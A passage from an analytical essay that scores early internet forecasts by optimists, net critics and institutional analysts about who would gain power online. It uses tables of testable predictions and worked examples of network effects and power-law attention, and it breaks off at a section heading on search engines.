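Kelly began by counting the possible connections in a network. If each of *n* people can contact the *n* − 1 others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) connections, which is close to *n*² when *n* is large. Four people have 12 connections and five have 20. A single network of 3,000 people has about nine million, while three separate networks of 1,000 have about three million between them. The formula exaggerates the value of size, because it treats every connection as equally useful and most people never contact most of the others. Even so, one large network is more valuable than the same people split among several small ones, as long as each member gains something when others join.

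Kelly derived a "law of increasing returns" from this, a term he took from the economist Brian Arthur. A network's value attracts members, who raise its value and attract still more. A company that gets slightly ahead, perhaps by luck, can therefore end up with most of the market. Kelly wrote that the network economy was at best "winner-take-most" and would "breed mono-sellers with great fertility". He also quoted Arthur's warning that a dominant company can use its hold on one technology to take over the next.

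Kelly was still an optimist because he thought these monopolies were mostly good for customers. He expected them to lower prices and improve quality, and thought the main danger was a loss of innovation once rivals gave up. His remedies included open systems and published source code. He also thought that a dominant company could collapse as quickly as it had grown, because a network becomes less useful to its remaining members as others leave.

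In his chapter on middlemen, Kelly predicted that there would be many new, overlapping ones. But marketplaces have network effects too, so middlemen should tend towards winner-take-most. If Kelly had applied increasing returns to them, he would have come close to describing the modern platform.

Tim O'Reilly came closer in *What Is Web 2.0* (2005). He argued that data was becoming the main source of value in software, and he expected companies to race to own certain classes of it, such as location, identity and product identifiers. Where data was expensive to collect, one supplier might sell it to everyone. In other cases, the winner would be the first company to attract enough users to build the database for it. Amazon, for example, had started with the same catalogue data as other booksellers, then added reviews and other material until its own records became the standard reference. O'Reilly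 also predicted that a free data movement would emerge within ten years in reaction to private databases. His forecast is easier to test than most from this period because he named a mechanism and a type of winner.

### Benkler and production without a market

Other optimists put their hopes in volunteers. The law professor Yochai Benkler argued in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) that people could produce an encyclopedia or an operating system without wages or a boss, because computers had become cheap enough for individuals to own and volunteers could divide large projects into small pieces. He expected this activity to limit the power of commercial media.

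*Sentence-sliced Text Chapter 7*, an online copy of the book's seventh chapter, applies the argument to politics. Benkler's main example was Sinclair, a broadcaster that reached a quarter of American households. Shortly before the 2004 election, Sinclair planned to make its 62 television stations show a film attacking John Kerry's war record, and fired a reporter who objected. Bloggers organised a boycott of its advertisers, and Sinclair abandoned its plan to broadcast the whole film.

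By then critics were arguing that attention online was concentrated too, because a few sites received most of the links and visitors. Benkler replied that the internet should be compared with twentieth-century mass media, not with a "utopian image" in which everyone is a pamphleteer. Millions of people could now speak in public at almost no cost, which had never been true of television. He also used research on links to argue that sites formed clusters around shared interests. Within a cluster, attention was spread more evenly, and moderately popular sites passed the best material up to the most popular ones.

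The comparison with television is a reasonable way to judge whether the internet improved public debate. It is less helpful for predicting who would hold power next, since a system can be more open than television and still acquire new owners. The argument about clusters also depended on thousands of independent people choosing what to link to, and would weaken if one company's software began choosing for them. Benkler acknowledged that new tools would undoubtedly replace the ones popular when he wrote. He also conceded that China was controlling its networks so effectively that no one could promise more than looser control in some authoritarian countries.

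### Kling on what went wrong

Kling had hoped for much the same thing as Benkler. In 1993 he expected the internet to shift power from large organisations to individuals, who would create and explore for themselves. Looking back 25 years later, he contrasts blogs, whose readers choose which writers to follow, with Facebook, whose software chooses for them.

He gives four reasons for the change. Later internet users were less skilled and more passive than the early ones, and gave up autonomy for convenience. Artificial intelligence made it cheaper for companies to control what each user saw. Entrepreneurs and investors came to believe that one firm would dominate each market, and gave the leaders enough money to undercut rivals or buy them. Finally, networks of equal computers worked badly as they grew, so services moved to large data centres. Kling also concedes that he and others had mistaken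 the computer for the means of production, which turned out to be large stores of user data and the software to exploit them. This is close to what O'Reilly had predicted.

Kling's explanation relies too heavily on attitudes. People may have joined Facebook because their friends were there, which would have drawn active users as well as passive ones. Investors' belief in a single winner cannot be a sufficient explanation either, because they also funded many dot-com companies that failed. Increasing returns help explain why some of their investments succeeded.

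Kling is more convincing about a lesson that he and others drew too early, that closed systems lose. They had seen America Online, which kept its subscribers inside a closed service, fade after being powerful in the mid-1990s. They had also seen Apple nearly fail while Microsoft, which was friendlier to outside developers, prospered. But the iPhone and Facebook, both fairly closed, then succeeded on a huge scale.

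### Eight forecasts to check

In the table below, O stands for optimist, and the last column again interprets what would refute each claim.

| No. | Forecast | Forecaster | Deadline | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Online markets cut transaction costs, and competition keeps middlemen's fees low | Gates | "Many years" | A few online middlemen charge high fees that sellers cannot avoid |
| O2 | Networks create more middlemen than they destroy | Varian, Kelly | None | The number of middlemen falls |
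| O3 | Increasing returns give most of each market to one or a few sellers, who keep prices low | Kelly | None | Markets stay divided among many firms, or the winners raise prices |
| O4 | Open markets and technology bring growth of 4% to 6% that benefits everyone | Schwartz and Leyden | About 2020 | Growth is slower, or a small group takes most of the gains |
| O5 | Demand shifts from hits to niches | Anderson | None | Hits keep or increase their share of online sales |
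| O6 | Freelancers in temporary teams replace much of the permanent workforce | Malone and Laubacher, Pink | None | Most people still have an employer, and large firms keep their share of jobs |
| O7 | Volunteers and non-profit groups become a lasting check on media owners | Benkler | None | A few companies decide what most people see |
| O8 | Companies race to own key kinds of data, and the winners gain a lasting advantage | O'Reilly | None | Rivals can easily obtain equivalent data |

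O1 and O3 can both come true only if dominant sellers behave as though they had competitors. O2 could come true alongside either, because it concerns the number of middlemen, not how much business each one handles.

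## The net critics' forecast: ownership would decide who gained

Net critics started with ownership, which Gates had left out of his description of a universal middleman. They reasoned that when any new technology arrives, some people already own the factories, wires and media companies. Those owners could pay to develop the uses that suited them and neglect the rest. The critics concluded that, unless the public intervened, the technology would mostly add to the owners' existing wealth and power.

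This argument explains well why cheap computers might not make people more equal. It is less useful for predicting which companies will gain, because it implies that somebody with capital will control the network, but not whether that will be an established company or a new one.

### Winner on the already powerful

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the argument a decade before the web became commercial. In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, Winner (1984) used "mythinformation" to mean an "almost religious conviction" that computers and easy access to information would automatically produce a better world.

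He divided the enthusiasts' case into four assumptions and rejected them all: people lack information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and wider access to information makes a society more equal. The US Army was turning away recruits who could not read its manuals, and sending them more information would not have helped. A citrus farmer who knows that a frost is coming can protect the crop, but people who know about a political problem may still have no way to fix it.

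Winner also wrote that owning a personal computer no more makes someone a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider makes them a match for the US Air Force. Everyone can gain computing power while the gap between individuals and large organisations stays the same or widens.

Winner expected the biggest gains to go to transnational corporations, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces. As evidence, he cited research from 1982 which found that powerful groups usually adapted computers to keep control. This forecast is too broad to score, since large organisations gain something from almost any useful machine. He also made two narrower claims that could more easily have proved wrong.

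One forecast was that the vast majority of new jobs would be low-paid service jobs, such as janitor, hospital orderly and fast-food worker, while robots and software took over more factory and office tasks. Ten years later, politicians were still promising better jobs. Vice President Al Gore told members of the Communications Workers of America union to expect 500,000 new information jobs within 18 months, according to *The Information Railroad*, a 1994 essay from syndicalist.us.

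The other forecast was about surveillance. Winner pointed out that people who bank, shop and send mail electronically leave "digitized footprints", which organisations can match and combine. He thought people who knew this might avoid political activity that could attract attention, even if nobody misused the records. He wrote that this might happen unless people took steps to prevent it. The forecast covers behaviour as well as technology, so it could be wrong about how people respond even if surveillance became universal.

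### The Californian Ideology

The best-known critical essay of the period was *The Californian Ideology* (1995), by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster in London. It described a belief that combined the hippies' dislike of authority with free-market economics. Left-wing supporters looked forward to an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak without censorship. Right-wing supporters looked forward to an "electronic marketplace", where anyone could become a successful entrepreneur. The Magna Carta took this right-wing view. Barbrook and Cameron argued that many people in the technology industry believed in both visions and criticised neither.

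Much of the essay, including its passages on the state's hidden role, describes the world as it was in 1995, so it can be checked for accuracy but not judged as a forecast. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that the American government had paid for almost all of the internet's development in its first twenty years, and that IBM built its first programmable digital computer after a request from the Defense Department. They also credited amateurs with inventing the personal computer and many of the net's programs. This history is a strong argument against the view that markets alone produced the internet. It is little help in predicting who would control the internet next, because a government can pay for a network and then hand it to private companies, as NSF did in 1995.

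Paulina Borsook, a former contributor to *Wired*, discussed some of the same issues in *Cyberselfish* (2000), a book about libertarian culture in Silicon Valley. She thought people there resented a government whose spending had helped to make them rich. This is also mainly a diagnosis rather than a forecast, since a company's power does not depend on how its staff feel about the government.

Barbrook and Cameron's account of the "virtual class" contains a forecast. They took the term from Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein, who used it differently. In *Global Algorithm 1.4*, the virtual class includes chief executives and consultants who tell everyone else, "Adapt or you're toast". Barbrook and Cameron applied the term mainly to programmers, engineers, game developers and other skilled workers. These workers earned good money and had a lot of control over where and how fast they worked,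 but each contract was for a fixed term, with no guarantee of another.

The forecast was that this control would last, because their labour "cannot be deskilled or mechanised". Barbrook and Cameron made a similar claim about artificial intelligence, which they considered a fantasy of obtaining slaves without guilt. Their claim, among the easiest of the net critics' claims to refute, was that technology could store or amplify labour but humans would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines.

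Barbrook and Cameron also warned of "another apartheid" between the "information-rich" and the "information-poor". They argued that telephone companies were neglecting poor inner-city districts and that many residents could not afford the new services. There was some evidence of neglect. In May 1994 a group of organisations that included the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People reported that telephone companies' first plans for advanced networks under-represented low-income and minority areas. But the forecast depended heavily on prices. If connections became cheap enough, poor people could get online and still own none of the companies they dealt with there.

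Barbrook and Cameron's alternative was for European governments to support fibre-optic networks much as France had supported Minitel, a network that its state telephone company launched in 1981. The company offered a free terminal to anyone who gave up the paper telephone directory. The state-funded terminals started a network effect, because the large group of users attracted businesses and community groups. Users still paid for calls, some at premium rates. Minitel is good evidence that a public network could succeed in one country, but the proposal is a recommendation, so it cannot be scored as a forecast.

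Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, accused Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of "a profound ignorance of economics". The charge is partly justified for their hopes for public works, since they did not estimate what the fibre network would cost, but it does not weaken their history of who paid for the internet.

### The conglomerates and the new television

Robert McChesney and Dan Schiller, American scholars of the political economy of communication, were more specific about who would gain. In McChesney's *Rich Media, Poor Democracy* and Schiller's *Digital Capitalism*, both published in 1999, they expected established media and telecommunications conglomerates to take over the net. These companies already owned films, news services and cables. They could advertise a website on their own television channels and afford to lose money on it for years. Monberg and Moore had made similar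 forecasts about the owners of the wires. The architect Michael Benedikt wrote in a 1994 essay, later collected by Elon University, that leaving the information superhighway to media conglomerates gave little hope of anything lovelier than a shopping mall.

Recent mergers seemed to support this view. Winner cited Disney's purchase of the ABC television network and Time Warner's purchase of Turner Broadcasting in "Cyberlibertarian Myths" (1997), which Fernhout (2010) quotes at length in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*. He asked why media companies were getting larger if electronic media were breaking up large organisations. Like Moore, he accused the Magna Carta of using the rights of individuals to defend enormous firms. The Magna Carta stated that the people, not the government, owned cyberspace, but by "the people" it meant private owners, who turned out to be mostly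 communications companies.

The forecast's weak point is its assumption that people would go online mainly for professional entertainment. A film library is a great advantage in that business, but it is worth much less if people mainly want to search for information, trade, or talk to friends. A company from outside the media industry could win those users.

Howard Besser, who contributed to the 1995 anthology of critical essays *Resisting the Virtual Life*, made a related forecast about what people would see. In *The Information SuperHighway*, he expected the new network to resemble broadcast television more than the internet of the time. Its commercial owners would sell information as a product and treat users as a mass audience. This was nearly the opposite of Gilder's forecast that every household would broadcast. The two men disagreed more about what the owners would find profitable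 than about what the technology could do.

### The cybernetic Wal-Mart effect

Richard Sclove, who ran the Loka Institute, a small research organisation in Massachusetts, was more concerned about shops. According to Elon University, he told the *New York Times* in 1994 that "Cyberspace is going to finish what Wal-Mart started". In a later interview, reproduced in the comments on Boing Boing's *In the early 1990s, this guy predicted how the Internet would turn out*, Sclove recalls coining the term "cybernetic Walmart effect" the same year.

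*Counter the Cybernetic Wal-Mart Effect* (Sclove, 2000) illustrated the idea with an example. Suppose a Wal-Mart opens outside a town, and half of the residents start doing a third of their shopping there. Downtown shops lose about 16.7% of their revenue, even though every resident still does most of their shopping downtown and nobody wants the shops to close. If the loss is enough to close some of them, people who preferred those shops have to go to Wal-Mart too, and more shops close. Sclove expected online shopping to have the same effect on a larger scale, because it could also take customers from travel agents, stockbrokers, accountants and local manufacturers.

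He had used similar reasoning about roads. Only about half of American families owned a car when Congress approved the interstate highways in 1956. Sclove and Scheuer (1994), in *The Ghost in the Modem*, blamed the decision on lobbying by carmakers, road builders and property firms. Homes and shops then moved to places that people could reach only by car, and public transport declined, so families who had managed without a car now needed one. Sclove and Scheuer saw no guarantee that people would have any more choice about going online.

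The feedback could close local shops, but Sclove needed economies of scale to explain why a few companies would replace them. He argued that the cost of attracting enough customers to a website would "overwhelmingly favor a few deep-pocketed, very un-local enterprises". In the later interview, he says he foresaw that a few very large companies would dominate, but the 1994 quotation mentions only the closures. It is therefore safer to date that forecast to the March 2000 essay. Amazon was nearly five years old by then, which makes the forecast less impressive, though many investors still expected thousands of online shops to prosper.

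Sclove's figure of 16.7% is an illustration, and whether such a loss would close a shop depends on the shop's costs. He accepted that online shoppers might enjoy more choice and lower prices. But he argued that shoppers were also citizens, and that a town whose economy depended on distant headquarters would have less control over its affairs. He proposed taxing online sales and giving some of the money to local governments. The computer scientist Sara Baase objected that such taxes would coerce both businesses and consumers.

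### Terranova on unpaid work

Tiziana Terranova, a lecturer at the University of East London, argued that critics had overlooked users' unpaid work as an important source of profit. In *Free labor* (2000), a message to the nettime mailing list, she called this work "the most consistent trait of the Internet economy". It included chatting, writing messages, building web pages and improving software, many of which people would not normally think of as work.

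Terranova's full essay, *Free Labor* (2003), uses America Online (AOL) as its main example. AOL relied on volunteers to host its chat rooms. In early 1999, seven of its 15,000 volunteers asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages. AOL had more than 30,000 volunteers in 1996, when, by *Wired*'s account, they helped it earn at least $7 million a month. That is about $230 a month for each volunteer, although these figures don't show how much of the money AOL would have earned without them.

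Terranova did not think unpaid work was always exploitation. Many volunteers enjoyed it, and early online communities had depended on people helping each other for pleasure. But she disagreed with Barbrook, who had come to see this sharing as a "gift economy" that would eventually replace capitalism. She thought companies and volunteers were already too dependent on each other for this to happen. In 1998, for example, Netscape published the code of its browser so hobbyists could repair and improve it. One writer on nettime suspected that the company, which was already hinting at job cuts, hoped to get its programming done for free.

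She forecast that commercial websites would continue to rely on users' work, and that established companies would take a disproportionate share of the profit. The first prediction has a clear mechanism, because a site needs new material to keep people coming back and users supply it more cheaply than employees. The second has the same weakness as McChesney and Schiller's forecast, because a new company can use free labour just as well as an old one.

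*From Terranova to Terra Firma* (2010) criticises the emphasis on what volunteers desired, which it suggests had displaced older concerns about how industry treats workers. The criticism is fair, because an employer can profit unfairly from people who like their work.

### Stoll expected too little

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and long-time internet user, is often remembered with the critics because he also attacked hype, but he made a different claim. In a February 1995 *Newsweek* article quoted by TheWrap, he wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and "no computer network will change the way government works". He answered "Uh, sure" to Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, according to the text reprinted in The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*.

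Stoll relied heavily on his own experience of the internet before the web. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018) notes that Stoll's book *Silicon Snake Oil* said little about the web, and quotes him as finding it easier to send a fax or post a letter than to use e-mail. He described real problems but assumed that nobody would fix them.

Net critics assumed that businesses would fix the problems because there was money to be made. Stoll expected local shops to survive because online shopping was poor, whereas Sclove expected it to become good enough to take their customers and force them to close. At most one could be right, and a single score for "pessimists" would hide their disagreement.

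### Eight forecasts from the critics

In the table below, C stands for critic. None of the forecasters set a date.

| No. | Forecast | Forecaster | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Established media and telecommunications conglomerates take over the net | McChesney, Schiller | Newer companies become more powerful online than the conglomerates |
| C2 | The network comes to resemble broadcast television | Besser | Ordinary users supply much of what people read and watch |
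| C3 | Online shopping closes many local shops, and a few large companies dominate it | Sclove | Local shops keep their share, or sales stay spread among many online firms |
| C4 | Without public action, poor people remain shut out of online services | Barbrook and Cameron | Most poor people get online through the market alone |
| C5 | Records of everyday transactions allow constant surveillance, and people become politically cautious | Winner | Organisations cannot combine the records, or people behave as before |
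| C6 | Most new jobs are low-paid service jobs | Winner | Most new jobs are skilled and well paid |
| C7 | Skilled technical workers keep control of their work because nobody can deskill or mechanise it | Barbrook and Cameron | Software does much of that work |
| C8 | Commercial sites depend on users' unpaid work, and established companies take most of the profit | Terranova | Sites pay most people who supply their material, or newer companies take most of the profit |

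C1, C2 and C7 are the riskiest forecasts, because each rules out an outcome that other people at the time thought likely. C4 will be hard to score wherever governments have subsidised access, because its condition is not met there.

### Barbrook and Schneider look back

In *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider (2023) asked Barbrook whether *The Californian Ideology* had got anything wrong. Barbrook replied, "I don't think so", though he thought the essay should have said more about how the Soviet Union's collapse had left no alternative to the American model. Earlier in the interview, he said that technology workers were now "just employed in routine jobs" and had started forming unions for that reason. This remark is hard to reconcile with C7.

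Barbrook acknowledged that he and Cameron did no research in the San Francisco Bay Area for the essay and relied on books, magazines and the net. They were setting up a master's degree in hypermedia studies and wrote partly to attract students, which is why the conclusion is so encouraging about "digital artisans". The course did well until the dot-com boom, when companies kept hiring its students away with very large salaries. Barbrook also conceded that a European Minitel would have been hard to build, because all the national telephone monopolies would have had to cooperate. This seriously weakens the essay's main alternative, since a network confined to France could not have competed with a global one for long.

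Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, assessed the ideology in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (2025). He writes that it seemed to retreat during Donald Trump's first term, when technology workers staged walkouts and made their employers drop military and surveillance contracts. By 2025, companies had laid off many of the staff who dealt with harmful content, and their chief executives stood behind Trump at his inauguration. The investor Marc Andreessen told the *New York Times* that the Californian ideology "was real and correct".

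Schneider's evidence supports Barbrook and Cameron's diagnosis. A prominent investor has accepted their label, and the alliance they described in 1995 between technology companies and the political right is easy to see. But most of this evidence concerns what executives believe and whom they support, so it does not settle any of the eight forecasts. The main exception is Schneider's remark that AI had begun to threaten jobs by writing code, which counts against C7.

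### Were the essays prophetic or vague?

A sceptic could say that people call these essays prophetic because the wording fits almost any bad outcome. For example, the publisher of a later edition of Barbrook and Cameron's essay says in its description that the corporate takeover of the net and the exposure of the National Security Agency's mass surveillance have "vindicated" them, but the essay contains no forecast of mass surveillance. The closest it comes is a remark that technologies of freedom were turning into "machines of dominance", whereas Winner had been far more specific eleven years earlier.

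Uluorta and Quill are similarly generous in *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (2022), connecting the electronic agora with social media, and the electronic marketplace with platform capitalism and a surveillance economy. But Barbrook and Cameron presented the agora and the marketplace as other people's dreams, and argued against both. The resemblance is therefore better evidence of foresight in the people who held those dreams, although none of them wanted the result. In *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (2023), Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider call the phrase "Californian Ideology" a "buzzword" that has been around for almost 30 years, and ask what exactly it means. Critics have applied it to so many things since 1995 that it will seem to have predicted many of them.

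The objection is weaker against McChesney and Schiller, who named the kind of company that would win, and against Sclove, who explained step by step how shops would close. It fails completely against the claim that nobody could mechanise skilled technical work, because that claim was precise enough for a single invention to disprove.

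## The institutional forecast: specific mechanisms would produce new gatekeepers

The net critics' argument from ownership did not show which companies would gain. Institutional analysts tried to work that out by studying particular programs, technical standards and licences. They wrote mostly for other scholars, so they seldom gave dates, and their forecasts are embedded in longer arguments.

Philip Agre, a computer scientist who taught information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied more of these mechanisms than most. Between 1994 and 2003 he wrote about privacy, markets, politics and file sharing.

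### How an activity becomes a record

In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), Agre contrasted two ways of thinking about privacy. The familiar one comes from experience of secret police and relies on images of watching, as in "Big Brother is watching". The other, which he called capture, has deep roots in ordinary business computing. Capture means reorganising an activity so that a computer can record it as it happens.

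Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, later divided capture into five stages, with library lending as an example:

1. Analysis: a systems analyst reduces lending to a list of things and actions. The things are readers and books. The actions include checking a book out, returning it and declaring it missing.
2. Articulation: the analyst writes a "grammar" that can generate every permitted sequence of actions. Under such a grammar, for instance, nobody can return a book that nobody has borrowed.
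3. Imposition: the library gets people to act in ways that fit the grammar. It might install an alarm and post a guard by the door, so that no book leaves until someone has checked it out.
4. Instrumentation: staff put a bar code on each book and scan it at every loan.
5. Elaboration: as the records accumulate, the library can use them for other purposes. Agre's examples included quality control and giving advice, but also marketing and surveillance.

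Winner's warning about "digitized footprints" left out the imposition stage. Agre explained why organisations would redesign banking and shopping to produce better records. He also pointed out that instrumentation is easy when people do something entirely through a computer, because their commands already match the grammar. A bookshop that wants to know which books customers picked up and put back would have to watch them, whereas a website can keep a log.

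Capture requires people to do extra work, such as swiping cards and filling in forms. This can slow down the job, and some people object to it. A designer can avoid these problems by letting the computer guess. Agre discussed a public display that followed the heads of passers-by and treated a glance as a sign of interest. He thought guessing was acceptable when mistakes did little harm, but that it would annoy people once the system's choices mattered to them. He probably underestimated how much guessing people would put up with, since video and social networking services now infer what users want from signs as rough as how long they watch.

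The Washington Post's *He predicted the dark side of the Internet 30 years ago* (2021) credited Agre with foreseeing that many organisations would collect data for many purposes, with no single "big brother" in charge, and that people would hand it over willingly. This is somewhat generous, because the newspaper chose Agre in hindsight and Winner had warned about combined records ten years before him. Agre's concept of capture also leaves open who will hold most of the records. A library, a bank and an employer could each keep their own without any of them becoming a gatekeeper.

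### How institutions absorb a technology

Agre (1998), in *Yesterday's tomorrow*, proposed a "digestion model" of how institutions change with new technology. People in an institution adopt the parts of a technology that help them do more of what they already do. This strengthens some activities more than others, which upsets the old balance and eventually produces a new one. Many people in the 1990s expected the internet to sweep away universities, political parties and other old institutions, much as new firms replace old ones in Joseph Schumpeter's theory of "creative destruction". Agre objected that Schumpeter was writing about firms. An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules, such as banking or the family, and banking can survive the failure of any particular bank.

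Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, developed the idea into an "amplification model". He wrote, "The Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces". One of his examples was opinion research, which computers had made cheaper. Candidates use it to find voters in the middle, so better research should produce closer elections. But American parties also use it to draw electoral districts, and a party that controls the process can create safe seats. Agre thought the second effect was much larger than the first in Congress, where few seats were seriously competitive.

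The example also shows that the model is difficult to refute, which is a weakness. Amplification is compatible with both closer elections and safer seats, and Agre conceded that nobody had enough information to add up all the forces involved. In 1982 James Danziger and colleagues had risked a more definite claim, reporting from a large study of American local governments that computers generally left power with whoever already had it. Agre did not want to commit himself to any such outcome. His model is still a good guide to what a forecaster should investigate.

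Gilder argued that because any computer on the internet can send data on the same terms as any other, power would pass from large organisations to individuals. Agre replied that this didn't follow, because power depends on much else, including a known brand and the low unit costs that come with large sales. In many information markets, he wrote, entry costs made established players "nearly impossible to dislodge". Someone who relied on that point alone in 1998 would have had little reason to expect Google to succeed, since it was a new company in a market that already had several search engines.

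### Why cheap information favours large firms

Malone and Laubacher argued that networks would shrink companies by making outside workers easier to find and coordinate. In *The Market Logic of Information*, Agre (2000) began with similar economics, drawn from a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase, but argued that networks do not necessarily make companies smaller, because they make it cheaper to manage employees as well as to deal with outsiders.

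Agre expected the cost of managing to fall further in many cases, because information is expensive to produce and very cheap to copy. Suppose a payroll system costs $10 million to develop. A company with 100 branches pays $100,000 per branch for it, while a company with 10,000 branches pays $1,000. Two companies that merge need only one such system. But the saving depends on every branch working the same way, so the merged company has a reason to sell or contract out operations that work differently. This would explain why companies around 2000 were merging at a record rate while outsourcing more of their work.

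The published abstract of *The market logic of information* forecasts a "globalized economy of focused monopolies", in which each company does one thing for the whole world. Agre acknowledged that he had left out many countervailing factors. The prediction that the monopolies would be focused is the part most likely to be wrong. A company that knows a great deal about its customers can use that knowledge to enter a second market, even if the work there is completely different, and the payroll argument doesn't rule this out.

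In *Cyberspace as American Culture* (2002), Agre concluded that events had already contradicted the belief that the internet would flatten hierarchies and remove middlemen. Many internet businesses looked like natural monopolies, and many of the successful ones were middlemen. He noticed that people kept believing it regardless of the evidence, and he traced this to an American distrust of institutions that was older than the country and to the hopes of religious settlers who had crossed the Atlantic to build perfect communities.

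His evidence about middlemen was strong, and it supported what Varian and Kelly had predicted. The mergers he cited were weaker evidence, since companies can undo them. AOL and Time Warner, for example, merged in that period and separated in 2009.

### The newcomer's choice between two networks

Economies of scale explain why a large company can charge low prices, but not why customers would choose it over a better rival. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed that choice in papers published in 1985 and 1994.

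Suppose joining a network is worth $1 to a person for each user they can reach on it. One network has 60 users and the other has 40, so a newcomer will join the larger one unless the smaller one is more than $20 cheaper or better. If the newcomer joins the larger network, the gap grows to $21, and the smaller network has to offer more to win the next person. Katz and Shapiro called this process "tipping".

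Now suppose the two networks interoperate, so that people on either can reach people on both. The newcomer gets 100 units from either network, so will choose between them on price and quality. E-mail providers already compete this way.

The same figures show why members of the larger network tend to stay. Each can reach 59 others. Someone who moved alone to the smaller network would reach only 40 and so lose 19 units, even if all 60 would be happier moving there together.

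They also show why owners and users disagree about interoperability. By Kelly's formula, the two networks provide 5,100 connections when separate (60 × 59 plus 40 × 39) and 9,900 when joined (100 × 99). Joining them nearly doubles the connections available to users, but the larger network's owner loses a lead of 20 users. Katz and Shapiro's 1985 paper found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society.

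Like Kelly's formula, the example treats every connection as equally useful, but a person whose ten friends all use the smaller network should join that one. Katz and Shapiro accepted that several networks can survive if people want different things, and they can also survive if people use two at once.

Agre applied their work to technical standards. A standard tends to persist once enough people own equipment that follows it, and he wrote that this gives competition among standards "a winner-take-all character". He thought markets in information technology were coming to resemble legislatures, because whoever won would set rules for a whole population. Unlike most warnings about monopoly at the time, his was mainly about rules rather than prices.

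### Apple's supposed defeat

Agre made his clearest mistake when he illustrated the argument with the personal computer. IBM had standardised the parts of its PC and let other companies compete to make them. As the PC became popular, those companies achieved economies of scale, which Agre said "ensured Apple's defeat".

This was a common view in 1998, and it was a sound explanation of why most desktop computers were not Macintoshes. But Agre treated the result as permanent. Network effects protect the winner in an existing market but give much less protection when a new kind of product appears, because every company starts with few users or none. Apple began selling phones in 2007, and the programs that outside developers wrote for them gave it a powerful network effect of its own.

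He had also drawn a lesson similar to Kling's, that markets tend to favour systems whose layers different companies can supply. The iPhone's success is evidence against both lessons. Forecasters who use winner-take-all arguments can also be right that a market will have one winner without identifying the company or how long it will stay on top. IBM's PC design won, but Microsoft and Intel made much of the money, and IBM sold its PC business in 2005.

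Agre made a similar error in his 2003 article on file sharing, "Peer-to-Peer and the Promise of Internet Equality". He anticipated how a computer company might gain control over music distribution, but named the wrong company. Peer-to-peer systems connect users' computers directly, with no central machine holding the files. Agre doubted that a pure version could survive if monopolies such as Microsoft altered their own systems to suit the record companies. A 2007 blog post, *Are P2P Technologies Really P2P?*, quotes this passage and points out that Apple took that role with iTunes. Apple opened its music shop in April 2003, two months after Agre's article.

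### Decentralised machines with central owners

The more lasting point in Agre's 2003 article was that how engineers arrange a network is different from how people govern it. Musiani quotes his summary in *Network architecture as internet governance*: "Decentralized institutions do not imply decentralized architectures, or vice versa." Agre added that the two develop together, so people should design them together where they can.

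Musiani's research includes the example of Wuala, a Swiss storage service that encrypted each user's files, broke them into fragments and spread these across other users' computers. Its developers presented this as proof that they could not read the files, but the program's code was secret, so users could not check. Wuala also kept central control over the service, although the storage was decentralised, and in September 2011 it stopped trading storage space between users.

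Phenomenal World (2019) makes the same distinction about guifi, a network in Catalonia whose members pass each other's traffic along. Such a mesh has no physical centre, but one organisation could still manage it, and its members need an ordinary internet provider to reach the rest of the world. *The myth of the decentralised internet* goes further and argues that the early internet only seemed decentralised, because users could start new services without asking anyone, while its infrastructure had centres of power from the beginning.

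Agre's claim only denies that one fact follows from another, so it is not a forecast. But Gilder's prediction of networks with "no center at all" depended on that inference, as did much of the hope people had for file sharing.

### Why attention is unequal when everyone can publish

In *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality* (2003), Clay Shirky, who wrote and taught about internet technology, examined the links to 433 blogs. Although nobody seemed to be in charge of blogging, the top 12 blogs had about 20% of the links and the top 50 had about half.

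Shirky argued that people discover blogs partly through other people, so each reader who chooses a blog makes the next reader slightly more likely to choose it too. Small early differences therefore grow, even if nobody cheats. The resulting distribution of attention tends to follow a power law, in which a site's attention is inversely proportional to its rank raised to some exponent.

With an exponent of 1, the second site gets half as much attention as the first and the third gets a third as much. If the first site gets 1 unit, the top ten together get 2.929 units (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/10). A thousand sites together get 7.485, so the top ten have 39% of the attention. With an exponent of 1.5, attention falls faster, so the second site gets 0.354 units and the top ten get 1.995. The total stays below 2.612 however many sites there are, so the top ten always have at least 76%.

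| Exponent | Number of sites | Top ten (units) | All sites (units) | Top ten's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.929 | 7.485 | 39% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2.929 | 14.393 | 20% |
| 1.5 | Unlimited | 1.995 | 2.612 | 76% |

How steeply attention falls with rank therefore matters a great deal. With an exponent of 1, the top ten's share shrinks slowly as new sites appear, but the first site's lead over the average site grows from about 134 times to about 69,000 times. The blogs Shirky studied were less unequal than this. If their links had followed the 1/rank pattern, the top 12 of 433 blogs would have had about 47% of the links, more than double their actual share.

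Even a steep curve falls short of monopoly. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000. If each site had a different owner, the thousand sites with an exponent of 1 would score about 290. The much steeper curve would score about 1,760, just under the 1,800 at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated.

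A large audience does not amount to platform power either. The most popular blogger cannot stop readers from opening another blog, or charge other people for permission to publish. Shirky thought the inequality was mostly fair because it came from thousands of free choices. The inequality would become a source of power if one company controlled something that all the sites needed, such as the means by which readers found them.

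### Search engines as gatekeepers

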